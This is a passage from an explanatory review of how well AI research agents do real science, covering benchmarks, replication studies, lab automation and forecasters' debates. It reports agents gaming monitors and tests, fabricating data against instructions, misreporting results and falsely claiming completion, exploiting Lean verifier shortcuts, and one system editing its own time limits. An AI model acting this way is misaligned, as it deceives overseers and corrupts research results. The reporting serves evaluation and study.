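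Chen and colleagues nevertheless do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents saw a score after every attempt. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the highest of so many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Humans submitted about four ideas for each failure, and the best of four would be about 3 points too high under the same assumptions.

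In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one human idea each and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. With a fast score to guide the search, the agents apparently didn't need a person to choose where they started. However, all the runs drew on a survey of human research, so they were not independent of human ideas.

A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Chen and colleagues excluded all these attempts, but the count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed.

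In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What people supplied | Who or what judged the work | Result |
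|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues | A workshop theme, and selection of the papers | Workshop reviewers | One of three papers above the threshold |
| Kirgis and colleagues | An open question | Authors who had studied the same question | Two clear rejections |
| Zhang and colleagues | A field | AI reviewers with the code, then the researchers | None of 117 at top-conference level |
| Fujimura | A broad area | AI reviewers | Five papers at or near workshop level |
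| Nam and colleagues | A published problem with its code and benchmarks | Benchmarks, AI reviewers and nine people | 86 of 107 methods improved; papers on a par with human ones |
| Chen and colleagues | Ten failures with tests | Automatic tests | All ten reduced |

The age of the models explains some of the differences. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. Their warning applies to the 2025 workshop test and to ResearchArena, whose agents ran older models than the later studies.

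The choice of model can't explain the sharpest disagreement, because Kirgis, Nam, Chen and their colleagues all used Claude Opus 4.8. The first two teams also worked on a similar scale, spending $3,000 on the model alone in one case and an average total of $3,765 in the other. But the tasks were very different. In two of the studies, an agent could try an idea, look at a trusted score and try again. In the shadow evaluations, it had to decide for itself whether an experiment was a fair test and whether the answer was good enough, and it failed at those decisions. Greenblatt found a similar contrast in software, where AI did much better on tasks that it could check itself.

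The judges also differed. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers, but it also recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that experts rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. In *MLReplicate* (2026), a comparison of several research systems, human reviewers were much more critical of ten papers than the automated review that had accepted them. Agreement between AI reviewers therefore can't replace the judgment of people who know the subject and can inspect the code.

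A better scaffold might account for part of ScientistTwo's success. It makes the system run ablations and answer criticism with new experiments, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations could respond with caveats. Giving ScientistTwo the same kind of unpublished question, without a benchmark, would help separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the benchmarks it was given. If it succeeded, the failures in the shadow evaluations would look like an engineering problem. If it failed in the same way, the agents would more likely be missing the judgment that ScientistTwo hadn't needed when it had benchmarks.

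## How far has AI come where research needs data, simulations or laboratories?

AI can turn a public dataset into a plausible paper in about an hour, and it can redo many published physics calculations correctly. It does much worse at writing a simulation from scratch or extending a scientist's work to that scientist's standard. In biology and chemistry, AI mostly proposes hypotheses and analyses data, while people run the experiments in between.

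### Papers from public datasets

Mass production of papers first became visible in health research. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data from interviews, examinations and blood tests of thousands of people, and anyone can download it. In 2025, Matt Spick of the University of Surrey and colleagues counted papers that link a single factor in NHANES to a single health condition. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between January and early October 2024. The timing fits the spread of language models, but the count doesn't show which papers AI helped to write. Paper mills, companies that sell manuscripts, may account for many of them.

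These papers are easy to automate because they follow a fixed template. The author picks a factor, such as a vitamin level, and a condition, such as depression. Almost everything else stays the same, including the files, the adjustments for age, sex and income, the regression and the tables. Following the template also means that agents don't have to make the decisions they handled badly in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, such as which test would answer the question and when to stop.

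The same template produces many false findings. Suppose a survey allows 1,000 pairs of a factor and a condition, and 50 of them reflect a real link. Tests at the usual 5% significance threshold will flag about 48 of the 950 pairs that have no link. If the tests also detect 80% of the real links, they find 40, so more than half of the 88 "significant" results are false.

A researcher who ran all 1,000 tests could correct for this, for instance by dividing the significance threshold by 1,000, though they would then miss some weak but real links. But if 1,000 authors each report one pair, every paper seems to contain a single test, and nobody makes the correction. When Spick and colleagues applied it to 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the links remained significant. Even those 13 may not be causal, since depression can change what people eat.

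#### Economics, political science and criminology

Social scientists have begun to automate more demanding studies. Project APE, at the University of Zurich, has agents pick a public policy, download data, estimate the policy's effect and write an economics paper. An AI judge compares these papers with ones from leading journals and usually rates the journal papers higher. In political science, Andrew Hall of Stanford University had the agent Claude Code extend his earlier study of voting by mail to more recent elections. An independent audit found the new data largely accurate, with some mistakes. Hall supplied the question and a research design that had already passed peer review, so this tested only how well the agent could carry out a planned study.

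The criminologist Wheeler (2026), in *Adventures in using AI to write papers*, describes a similar division of labour. He used spare credits on a $20 subscription to have AI write up some ideas he had carried around for years. One paper, on making reoffending predictions fairer between groups, took about an hour in total. He considers the data and code mostly good as they are, but guesses that the prose would need another 20 hours or more. He is fairly sure he could publish all the papers in mainstream or mid-tier criminology journals, though no journal has tested that belief, and he doesn't claim the ideas are new outside criminology.

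Wheeler doubts that AI could have come up with interesting ideas itself. Journal editors have told him that submissions roughly doubled in the past year. That is hearsay, but it fits the prediction that AI would produce manuscripts analyzing public data early and trustworthy findings from that data later.

### Rerunning published physics

Two studies from early 2026 give very different impressions of how well AI handles simulations. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, gave agents 30 papers from 11 areas of physics. The agents had to write the simulation code from scratch and reproduce the published numbers. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper themselves, which gave the graders reference results. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%, a weighted average of four marks:

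| Mark | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the method | 5% | 78 |
| Correct code | 30% | 43 |
| Accuracy of the data | 60% | 21 |
| Completeness | 5% | 92 |

The agent understood most of the papers and delivered nearly all the files, but most of its numbers were wrong. A full reproduction required scores of more than 90% on all four measures, and no agent achieved that on any paper.

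Many of the errors were small. In one task, a missing factor of *i*, the square root of −1, made a whole array of results unusable. In others, the program ran without an error message but gave wrong values, which the agent accepted. Qiu and colleagues also caught agents making up data. When one simulation proved too difficult, the agent drew the curves from a simple formula with constants it had chosen in advance, although the instructions forbade this.

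*ai is bad at physics*, an online commentary, attributes these results partly to an older model and a minimal scaffold, and calls for a rerun with Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The objection is reasonable, since GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 28.5% in a second scaffold. We know of no published rerun.

An older benchmark, CORE-Bench, shows how quickly such results can go out of date. It tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results using the paper's original code. According to Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better once it ran in a scaffold built on Claude Code, especially after people corrected some grading errors. The organisers have declared the benchmark solved. But the agents in *PRBench* had no code to start from, and they failed at writing it.

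#### The recheck of 111 papers

*Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026) reports much better results. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had two to four hours per paper to redo calculations from 111 published papers. All the papers used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program that computes the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The agent's result was within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 numerical claims.

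Differences in software probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Huang's agent ran a program that physicists had developed over many years, while the agents in *PRBench* had to write their own. Huang's agent also decided which claims it could attempt in the time available, and the claims it left out do not count against it. A newer model can't explain the gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out in February 2026.

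The agent's instructions also mattered. In early runs, it often wrongly rejected calculations as impossible in Quantum ESPRESSO. Huang then added two short text files on the program's commands and settings, and a rule to consult them before rejecting a calculation. After that, the agent no longer made this mistake in a test on 15 papers.

The agent raised substantive concerns about 47 of the papers (42%) without being asked to criticise them. Of its 88 concerns, 85 came up only after it had run a calculation. In one case, a paper gave 571 millielectronvolts for a gap between two energy levels in tungsten disulphide, while the agent calculated 429 and experiments give 400 to 410. The concerns are not confirmed errors, and Huang alone classified them. Huang points out that peer reviewers had presumably removed most of the mistakes that a careful reader can spot, which makes calculation look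 more necessary than it would be for unreviewed papers.

Huang then had agents examine one paper in depth, a study of very small transistors. They wrote a six-page critique arguing that the paper's main conclusion fails for the smallest devices because the paper leaves out electrical resistance at the contacts. This paper needed more human help than the others, including about a week of work with an agent to repair an old simulation program. A reviewer of Huang's own paper later found that the agent had misinterpreted one of its results by fitting a straight line to points that should follow a curve. The calculation had run correctly, so running it again would not have exposed the mistake.

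More review by AI might catch errors of interpretation. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes agents that analyse particle-physics data and whose work must pass a panel of AI reviewers after every phase. One reviewer sees only the physics question and the finished work, so that it judges them as an outside referee would. Huang leaves open how reliably such reviews would catch errors of interpretation.

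### Finding a method without the paper

Reproduction tests whether an agent can follow a known method. *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether it can find one. Its builders turned 90 papers from Nature-family journals into tasks with the data but without the paper or its method. Each agent had four hours and no web search. The benchmark compares its score with the published one:

g = (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

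The sign is reversed for measures such as error, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%.

The 17.8% may understate how often the agent made a real improvement, because the 10% margin is impossible on some measures. If the published score is 0.95, for example, a perfect score of 1 is only 5% better. But agents could also see their scores on the hidden test data and submit again, which inflates both figures.

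Most successes came from familiar techniques. *NatureBench* attributes 45.5% of them to recasting a scientific problem as a standard prediction task. It attributes 45.1% of failures to a poor choice of method and 24.4% to too little computing. However, a better method might not have prevented many of those failures. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the methods in the original papers and came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 tasks. Without the papers, it had matched or beaten the published result on 33. Four hours on one processor seems to have been a tight limit even for an agent that knew what to do.

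The tasks also cover a narrow part of science. The builders started with about 2,500 research articles and excluded laboratory studies, pure theory and papers without complete public data. The resulting 90 tasks come from less than 4% of the articles.

### Following up a scientist's idea

*PRBench* and *NatureBench* both predate the strongest current models. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished research directions that follow up their own papers. All 15 need only a computer, and the scientists listed the conditions that a successful paper would have to meet. The agents received these conditions along with the original paper, code and data. They had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times.

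Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper did not match its code or its numbers conflicted with the records.

None of the 135 papers passed, but that result makes them look worse than they were, because one unmet condition was enough to fail. The most common fault, in 128 papers, was inadequate files or records, such as a missing plan or training log. Many papers by people might fail for the same reason. But 83 of the 135 also missed the scientific targets, which better record-keeping would not have fixed.

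GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. Favouritism could have widened its lead over the other agents, but it can't explain why GPT-6 Astra failed every one of its own papers.

The share of papers that misreported their results varied widely between models. According to Lee and colleagues, the reported numbers contradicted the records in 14 of 15 papers by Claude Opus 5, five by the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a test of an older system, the AI Scientist-v2, in which researchers added noise to a dataset so that very high accuracy was impossible. The system still reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%, apparently because it had made up data and claimed to have used the original. As in ResearchArena, made-up results seem to be a problem that developers can greatly reduce.

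Poor judgment about unfinished work seems harder to fix. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 papers, and in 58 of them the agent had accepted a limited check as evidence that it had met a broader requirement. One agent, running Claude Fable 5, checked its progress against a list of scheduled runs that omitted four planned experiments, and so counted 41 out of 41 as complete. Another, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found that its method did worse than the existing one on all three new materials it tried, but wrote the paper anyway. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same habit in machine learning, where agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

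Agents do better on shorter tasks with automatic tests, and they are improving fast. Terminal-Bench's science edition, released in August 2026, has 70 tasks that researchers contributed from their own work. Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0% of them, compared with 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Reviewers rejected tasks that leading models already solved easily, so the 30% is a poor measure of how much scientific work AI can do, and the difference between the two versions is more informative.

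### Biology and chemistry: people at the bench

AI systems for biology usually search the literature and propose a hypothesis, which people then test in the laboratory. The system may also analyse the resulting data. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, is an example. Undark reports that it identified a possible drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the results. People did the experiments. The drug, ripasudil, was already used in Japan to treat glaucoma, another eye disease.

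Kosmos, a later system from the same group, reads papers and analyses datasets for up to 12 hours at a time. Its builders had independent scientists check statements from its reports. The scientists judged 79% of the statements accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted or combined findings. This matches the physics results, where agents could often calculate correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

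Google's AI co-scientist uses several agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In its best-known test, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The team had worked out the answer over several years but had not yet published it. After two days, the system ranked the same answer first. But it had received an earlier paper by the team that contained an important part of the idea, so reaching the answer was a smaller step than the years of laboratory work suggest.

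| Finding | Who tested it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Robin: ripasudil for vision loss | FutureHouse's own scientists | An effect on retinal cells in a dish, not a benefit to patients |
| Kosmos: seven reported discoveries | Academic partners of the builders | Three repeat findings that people had already made; the other four need more independent work |
| AI co-scientist: spread of bacterial DNA | Penadés and colleagues, before they asked the system | The hypothesis was right, and people had it first |
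| AI co-scientist: drugs for liver scarring | Researchers at Stanford University | An effect in laboratory-grown liver tissue |

In most of these cases, the people who confirmed a finding had helped to build or test the system. Their experiments may be sound, but replication by a laboratory with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence. The table also leaves out untested hypotheses, so it can't show how often the systems are right.

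#### The dispute over an enzyme

A working experiment doesn't show who had the idea. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to an article in The New York Times titled *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

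If the group's account is correct, people knew about the system first, but that alone wouldn't show that Claude drew on what the group had shared. More laboratory work can't settle whether it did, because the answer depends on what information reached the model. Outsiders would need the prompts and logs, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses each experiment and robots carry it out, as with the robot scientist Adam. Undark reports that researchers at the US federal laboratories Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley have developed fully automated laboratories for materials research.

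The Berkeley one, A-Lab, mixes and heats powders to make solid compounds that computer models predict to be stable. In 2023, its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software judged whether each attempt had worked from the pattern of X-rays the product scattered. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. In their view, many of the products were known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the models had predicted. The robots had done the physical work, but the automatic check could not reliably distinguish new compounds from known ones.

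Such a laboratory works best when its goal is a number that instruments can measure directly. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The model tried more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and, by the companies' account, reduced the cost of making one standard protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials. Like raising a benchmark score, the task had a known procedure, a single objective and results from each round to guide the next.

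Neither laboratory could easily switch to another field, because A-Lab can't grow cells and a robot that dispenses liquids can't heat powders to a thousand degrees.

### Does help at the desk carry over to the bench?

Where there are no robots, AI can still tell people what to do. Hong and colleagues tested how much this helps in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical biology tasks. One group could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet.

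The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the central series of tasks. There was weak evidence that it did better on some individual steps. Few people in either group completed the whole series, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The models tested are now more than a year old, and the result is weak evidence about experienced scientists, who know which advice to ignore and how a procedure should look when it is going well. But it shows that a model can give good answers without the user succeeding in the lab. A novice has to notice that a sample looks wrong before asking a model about it, and has to carry out the advice by hand. Newer models that can process live video of the work might help novices notice problems. Carrying out the advice still requires practice or a robot, and in either case the cells need time to grow.

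## How can one tell an obstacle that engineering will remove from one that needs a new method?

An obstacle is probably an engineering problem if it shrinks with newer models, a better scaffold or more computing power, if people have overcome it in another field, or if a program can score success. By these signs, invented citations, broken software and reports that contradict an agent's own records are engineering problems. Agents' readiness to accept weak evidence that their work has succeeded is harder to classify.

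### What forecasters mean by "schlep"

Forecasters use "schlep" to mean tedious work that needs no new idea. It played a large part in a November 2023 discussion about how soon AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Habryka's *AI Timelines* gives the three participants' median estimates as four years for Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), 13 for Ajeya Cotra (of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy), and 40 for Ege Erdil (of Epoch).

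Cotra had expected useful products based on language models to arrive about two years earlier than they did. She thought models were still poor at learning a new skill from a few examples and at coping with unusual inputs, and that fixing this would take more scale or more schlep (tedious work). Kokotajlo admitted he had also underestimated schlep, but thought it would delay AI by a few years at most. He also expected AI to do much of this work itself once it could stand in for a remote engineer.

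Kokotajlo allowed for delays by adding about three years to his estimate, while the other side preferred to multiply. A 20-year estimate becomes 23 years if you add three and 40 if you double it. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. For example, people don't halve the slope of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for projects overrunning. For research agents, we have measured trends for some obstacles, such as the length of task they can complete, but only imagined steps for others, such as good judgment about experiments.

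Erdil also expected "a boring process of engineering", together with better algorithms and hardware. Kokotajlo asked why it should take 30 years and not three or 300. Erdil answered that he was giving the odds he would bet at, based on intuition. Two people can therefore agree that most of the remaining work is engineering and still differ tenfold on how long it will take.

### Can schlep explain any delay?

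A reader of the discussion asked how there could be enough schlep to explain why AI had achieved so little by then, yet little enough for AI to get through in four years. If the word covers both, people can use it to explain any delay and justify any forecast.

One reply was that most of the tedious work expected is research and development rather than selling products. A system may need no major new idea and still fail because many small details are wrong, then start working once people fix them. For example, an agent that gets each step of a 20-step experiment right 90% of the time completes the whole experiment only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

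This reply shows that the forecast is consistent but doesn't make the forecast testable, because a system that needs only small repairs and one that lacks an essential idea can both fail for years. Telling them apart requires measuring how well each part works. In the example, the success rate of each step would rise well before the agent could reliably finish the experiment.

Another reader, commenting on *AI Timelines*, said that language models lacked long-term memory and a way to work by exploration and revision. The reader thought workarounds, such as searching stored notes, would be too rigid for a software project that takes a person a week. Kokotajlo thought a few years of tinkering might make them work. Agents have since completed much larger software projects, helped by newer models as well as by notes and subagents, so engineering has largely removed this obstacle where tests can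 guide the work.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed a bet that separates engineering from judgment. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, wanted AI to build and run his machine learning experiments while he designed them and interpreted the results. He thought this would probably be possible within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents handled the engineering well but made mistakes interpreting the results, which supports Kokotajlo's division of labour.

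### Lifland's benchmarks and gaps

Eli Lifland, another forecaster, later offered a more testable argument about AI research. It has four steps:

1. **Choose an endpoint.** Lifland chose AI that makes algorithmic progress about five times faster. He thought this would take nearly full automation of research engineering, plus the judgment of at least a median researcher at an AI company.
2. **Extrapolate the closest benchmark.** He used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, and gave models about a 50% chance of reaching its ceiling by the end of 2025.
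3. **List the gaps between the benchmark and the endpoint.** Real projects take longer, give worse feedback and involve larger bodies of code, and the AI must also become much cheaper or faster than people. Lifland allowed for unknown gaps as well.
4. **Estimate how long each gap will take to close.** He found it plausible that AI would reach the endpoint by the end of 2028, but considered this the most uncertain step because there was little data on how fast the gaps were closing.

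A critic argued that the list left out the most important gap, the ability to invent new concepts. If AI needs such concepts to advance much further, automating the engineering may not produce them. Kokotajlo replied that experts had repeatedly said language models could not do some task without a new approach, and that the models had then done it a year or two later. He also asked how anyone could measure progress on the supposed gap.

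Past objections have failed, which is a reason to doubt the next one, but this can't show that every remaining obstacle is of the same kind. Kokotajlo's request for a measurement is more useful, and we can apply it to research agents with five tests.

### Five tests

1. Does the failure shrink when newer models repeat the task?
2. Does a better scaffold fix it with the same model?
3. Does more time or computing help?
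4. Has someone solved the same problem in another domain?
5. Can a program score success, so that developers can train a model on it?

Success with known methods is usually stronger evidence than failure. If known methods remove an obstacle once, they were sufficient. Repeated failure makes it more likely that a new method is needed but doesn't prove this, because the next attempt might succeed with a better scaffold or more data.

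### Newer models on the same task

Gusev and Bernal Neira collected benchmarks that people had run again on later models, and all four show large gains.

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier best | Later best | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Reproduce a paper's results with its own code | 21% in 2024 | 78% in late 2025 | The scaffold changed too |
| MLE-bench | Compete in machine learning contests | 17% in October 2024 | 64% in February 2026 | These are the best entries at each date, not one system retested |
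| Terminal-Bench Science | Carry out tasks from real research | 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% for GPT-6 Astra | The developer reported the later score |
| FrontierMath | Solve research-level problems with known answers | Under 2% in November 2024 | 98% in September 2026 | The later score is on a different test set |

The Terminal-Bench figures need the most care. The benchmark's team measured the 10% and a score of 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 65% and a score of 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 came from developers. Later gains also look larger because the reviewers had picked tasks that were hard for the leading models at the time.

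The four benchmarks may not be typical either. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for several other benchmarks. On one that tests replication of machine learning papers, the best agent of early 2025 scored 27% and people scored 41%. If developers prefer to rerun benchmarks they expect to do well on, the published gains overstate the typical gain.

A benchmark can also be solved while a closely related weakness remains. CORE-Bench's organisers announced on 3 December 2025 that it was solved, according to *Insights*, the benchmark project's news page. But the agents in *PRBench*, which had to write the code themselves, still failed a few months later. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra has nearly reached the ceiling of FrontierMath but failed on almost all of Epoch AI's open Erdős problems.

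### The same model in a better scaffold

CORE-Bench also illustrates the second test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the organisers' own scaffold and 78% in one built on Claude Code, which Princeton credits Nicholas Carlini with submitting. The model was the same, so engineering alone nearly doubled the score. Carlini also found that grading errors in nine tasks had understated the agents' performance.

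The older Claude Opus 4.1 reached 51% in the organisers' scaffold and did worse in Claude Code. Anyone who had used only the organisers' scaffold would have concluded that the newer model was worse at reproducing papers. It is therefore worth trying more than one scaffold before attributing a failure to the model.

The tasks must also be the same. Gusev and Bernal Neira contrast ScientistTwo's success with the rejected papers from the shadow evaluations, which used the same model, and suggest that a better system can overcome a reported limit. They acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because only ScientistTwo had a score to improve.

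More scaffolding can make results worse. Gusev and Bernal Neira built several generations of research tools before concluding that the structure they kept adding restricted the models and slowed them down. Their final procedure has no approval steps and no program that sets the order of work. They see this as an example of Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods which use more computing power beat carefully designed structure.

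Kong and colleagues put more weight on design, concluding from their survey that coordination, records of where results came from, and feedback seem to matter as much as model size. The two views are compatible if they concern different parts of a scaffold. The Purdue researchers removed the steps at which agents had to wait for people but kept reviews by fresh agents, which are a form of feedback. The two text files that stopped Huang's agent from wrongly rejecting calculations likewise gave it information without planning its work. Scaffolding may help when it adds information or checks, but hinder when it makes decisions that the model could make well itself.

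### More time or computing

If more computing can remove an obstacle, falling prices will make the solution affordable. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the cost of a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about five to ten a year on the benchmarks people have measured. If that continues, a run that costs $100,000 today will cost $10,000 to $20,000 in a year and $1,000 to $4,000 in two.

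More time and money help only if an agent can use them well. On AI research tasks, agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts under short time limits but worse under long ones. The agents in the shadow evaluations stopped with more than half of their model budgets unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped them.

Failure on a small budget is weak evidence that an attempt with a large one would fail too. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used ten thousand agents, far more than any ordinary benchmark allows. It is best to test several budgets and see whether the results keep improving or level off.

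### A solution in another domain

A missing idea may already exist in another field. In 1982, Judea Pearl proposed belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in networks of related variables. In the debate over Lifland's argument, the critic cited it as an idea that faster engineering would not have produced sooner, since the method can work on a 1960s computer. The statistician Radford Neal then pointed out that Robert Gallager had published the same algorithm in 1962, as a way to correct errors in transmitted data. Neal had noticed the match only in 1996.

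An agent that had read both literatures might have found the connection much earlier, and searching more papers is an engineering task. But the agent would still have needed some insight, because Gallager had not seen that his method applied to probability problems in general, and Pearl had limited his to tree-shaped networks, where it gives exact answers. The method's full value came from combining Gallager's willingness to approximate with Pearl's wider range of problems.

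Success in one domain doesn't always carry over to the next. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment with 758 consultants in which a model greatly helped them on tasks within its abilities but made them do worse on a similarly difficult task outside those abilities. Weak transfer between tasks was one of Erdil's main reasons for expecting slow progress. He said he would probably change his view substantially if an AI trained on other kinds of video game learned to play a first-person shooter decently in about an hour.

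Cotra thought developers could get around weak transfer by training models directly on valuable skills, such as machine learning engineering. If so, transfer matters less than which skills developers can train.

### A score for training

If a program can score success at a task, developers can train a model on that score, as Wei's law suggests. The main danger is that the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which can happen even with a verifier as strict as Lean.

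Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two cases from 2026. In one project, 34 of 71 tasks passed Lean's check because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another, an audit rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. The placeholder is easy to catch, since Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on. The shortcut does not appear in that list, because it changes the meaning of the statement and leaves the proof formally valid. Catching it takes a person or an agent who knows what the statement was meant to say.

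### Obstacles that have fallen

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist needed people to write a code template for each experiment, and the 2025 version did not. The need for templates shows most of the signs of an engineering problem. The later system had newer models and a branching search through variations of its own code, though we can't tell how much each contributed. Coding agents were already writing programs outside research, and a crash shows immediately that a program has failed.

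The need for a template went away, but some problems with the code remained. The 2025 system often produced programs that ran but did not correctly implement the paper's main idea. Such mistakes don't trigger error messages, so they are harder to train on.

Invented citations are even easier to fix. Early chat models made up references because they wrote them from memory. An agent can avoid this by finding and opening a source before citing it. Gusev and Bernal Neira report an audit of 1,814 references in 49 papers by ScientistTwo, which checks its references as it works. The audit found no invented references.

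None of the 1,814 references was invented, so the true rate is probably below 0.17% (the standard 95% limit, three divided by the number of references). The papers average 37 references each, so at most about one paper in 16 would contain an invented one. In ResearchArena, by contrast, between 8% and 72% of papers had made-up references, depending on the agent. The remedy exists, but it helps only when people build it in, and it doesn't guarantee that a genuine source supports the sentence that cites it.

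### Obstacles that remain

The same tests suggest that most current obstacles to longer and more reliable work are engineering problems. The table gives a judgment for each.

| Obstacle | Newer models help? | Better scaffold helps? | More time or computing helps? | Solved elsewhere? | Can be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken software environments | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, in software | Yes |
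| Long runs | Yes | Yes | A little | Partly | Partly |
| Paywalled literature | No | Only with access | No | Yes, by open preprints | Yes |
| Reports that contradict the records | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in software testing | Yes |
| Weak checks accepted as success | Unclear | Unclear | Not so far | Only with strict tests | Rarely |

#### Broken software environments

Research code often fails on a new computer because it needs an old version of another program or a file the authors forgot to include. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can handle such dependencies, so its rising scores are direct evidence of progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations also repaired crashing machines.

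Some attempts to reproduce research also fail because the code is unavailable, and an agent can't repair a program it doesn't have. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce only about a quarter of them.

Giving agents more freedom to repair their environment also creates a security risk. Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents had full access to their computer, admit they gave security too little thought. They recommend running agents on a dedicated machine with few credentials and no access to live systems. An early version of The AI Scientist had already edited the time limits its builders had set.

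#### Long runs

Keeping agents busy for days is easier than having them keep one large piece of work in order. Kong and colleagues describe FARS, a system that produced 100 papers in a 228-hour run. That is about 2.3 hours per paper, so the run was a long series of short projects.

A coding benchmark hosted by Snorkel AI tests the harder skill by making agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code, across 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69% of checkpoints, but solved only 16% by the benchmark's strictest measure.

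Newer models help. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, passed the core tests at 54% of checkpoints, although the set of problems may have changed since then. More computing helps much less. By the strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra solved 32 checkpoints at its highest effort setting, at $3.87 per checkpoint, and 29 at medium effort, at $1.33 per checkpoint. The medium-effort run used a slightly newer version of the same scaffold.

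The wider trend also suggests an engineering problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the length of software and research tasks that agents complete in half of their attempts has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months for recent models. However, these tasks come with tests, so the trend may not hold for long projects in which an agent has to judge its own progress.

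#### Paywalled literature

Improving a model doesn't give it access to closed papers. The Purdue agents took both their problems and their methods only from the papers they could reach. A claim that a result is new therefore means only that nobody found it in the accessible literature. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a tool that checks whether mathematical results are new, which found nothing when the earlier source was outside the collections it searched.

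Better search can solve part of the problem. In one test of literature discovery, models found less than a tenth of the hardest targets, and searching the full text of papers worked clearly better than searching the open web. But full-text search requires access to the papers. Open preprints already provide that access in much of mathematics and machine learning, so paywalls count as an engineering obstacle as defined here. The remaining work is licensing, scanning and publishing policy, and AI companies can't do all of it alone.

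#### False reports of completion

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best agents finished 20. Across ten models run in the Claude Code scaffold, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. If an agent finished 20 workflows and falsely claimed to have finished three quarters of the other 77, it would report about 78 successes, only about a quarter of them real.

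Reports that contradict an agent's own records should be fairly easy to reduce. A program can check whether a promised file exists and whether a number in the paper matches the log. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that automated verifiers caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, though they caught fewer mismatches between paper and code. Lee and colleagues also found that the newer of two Claude Opus versions made fewer such reports.

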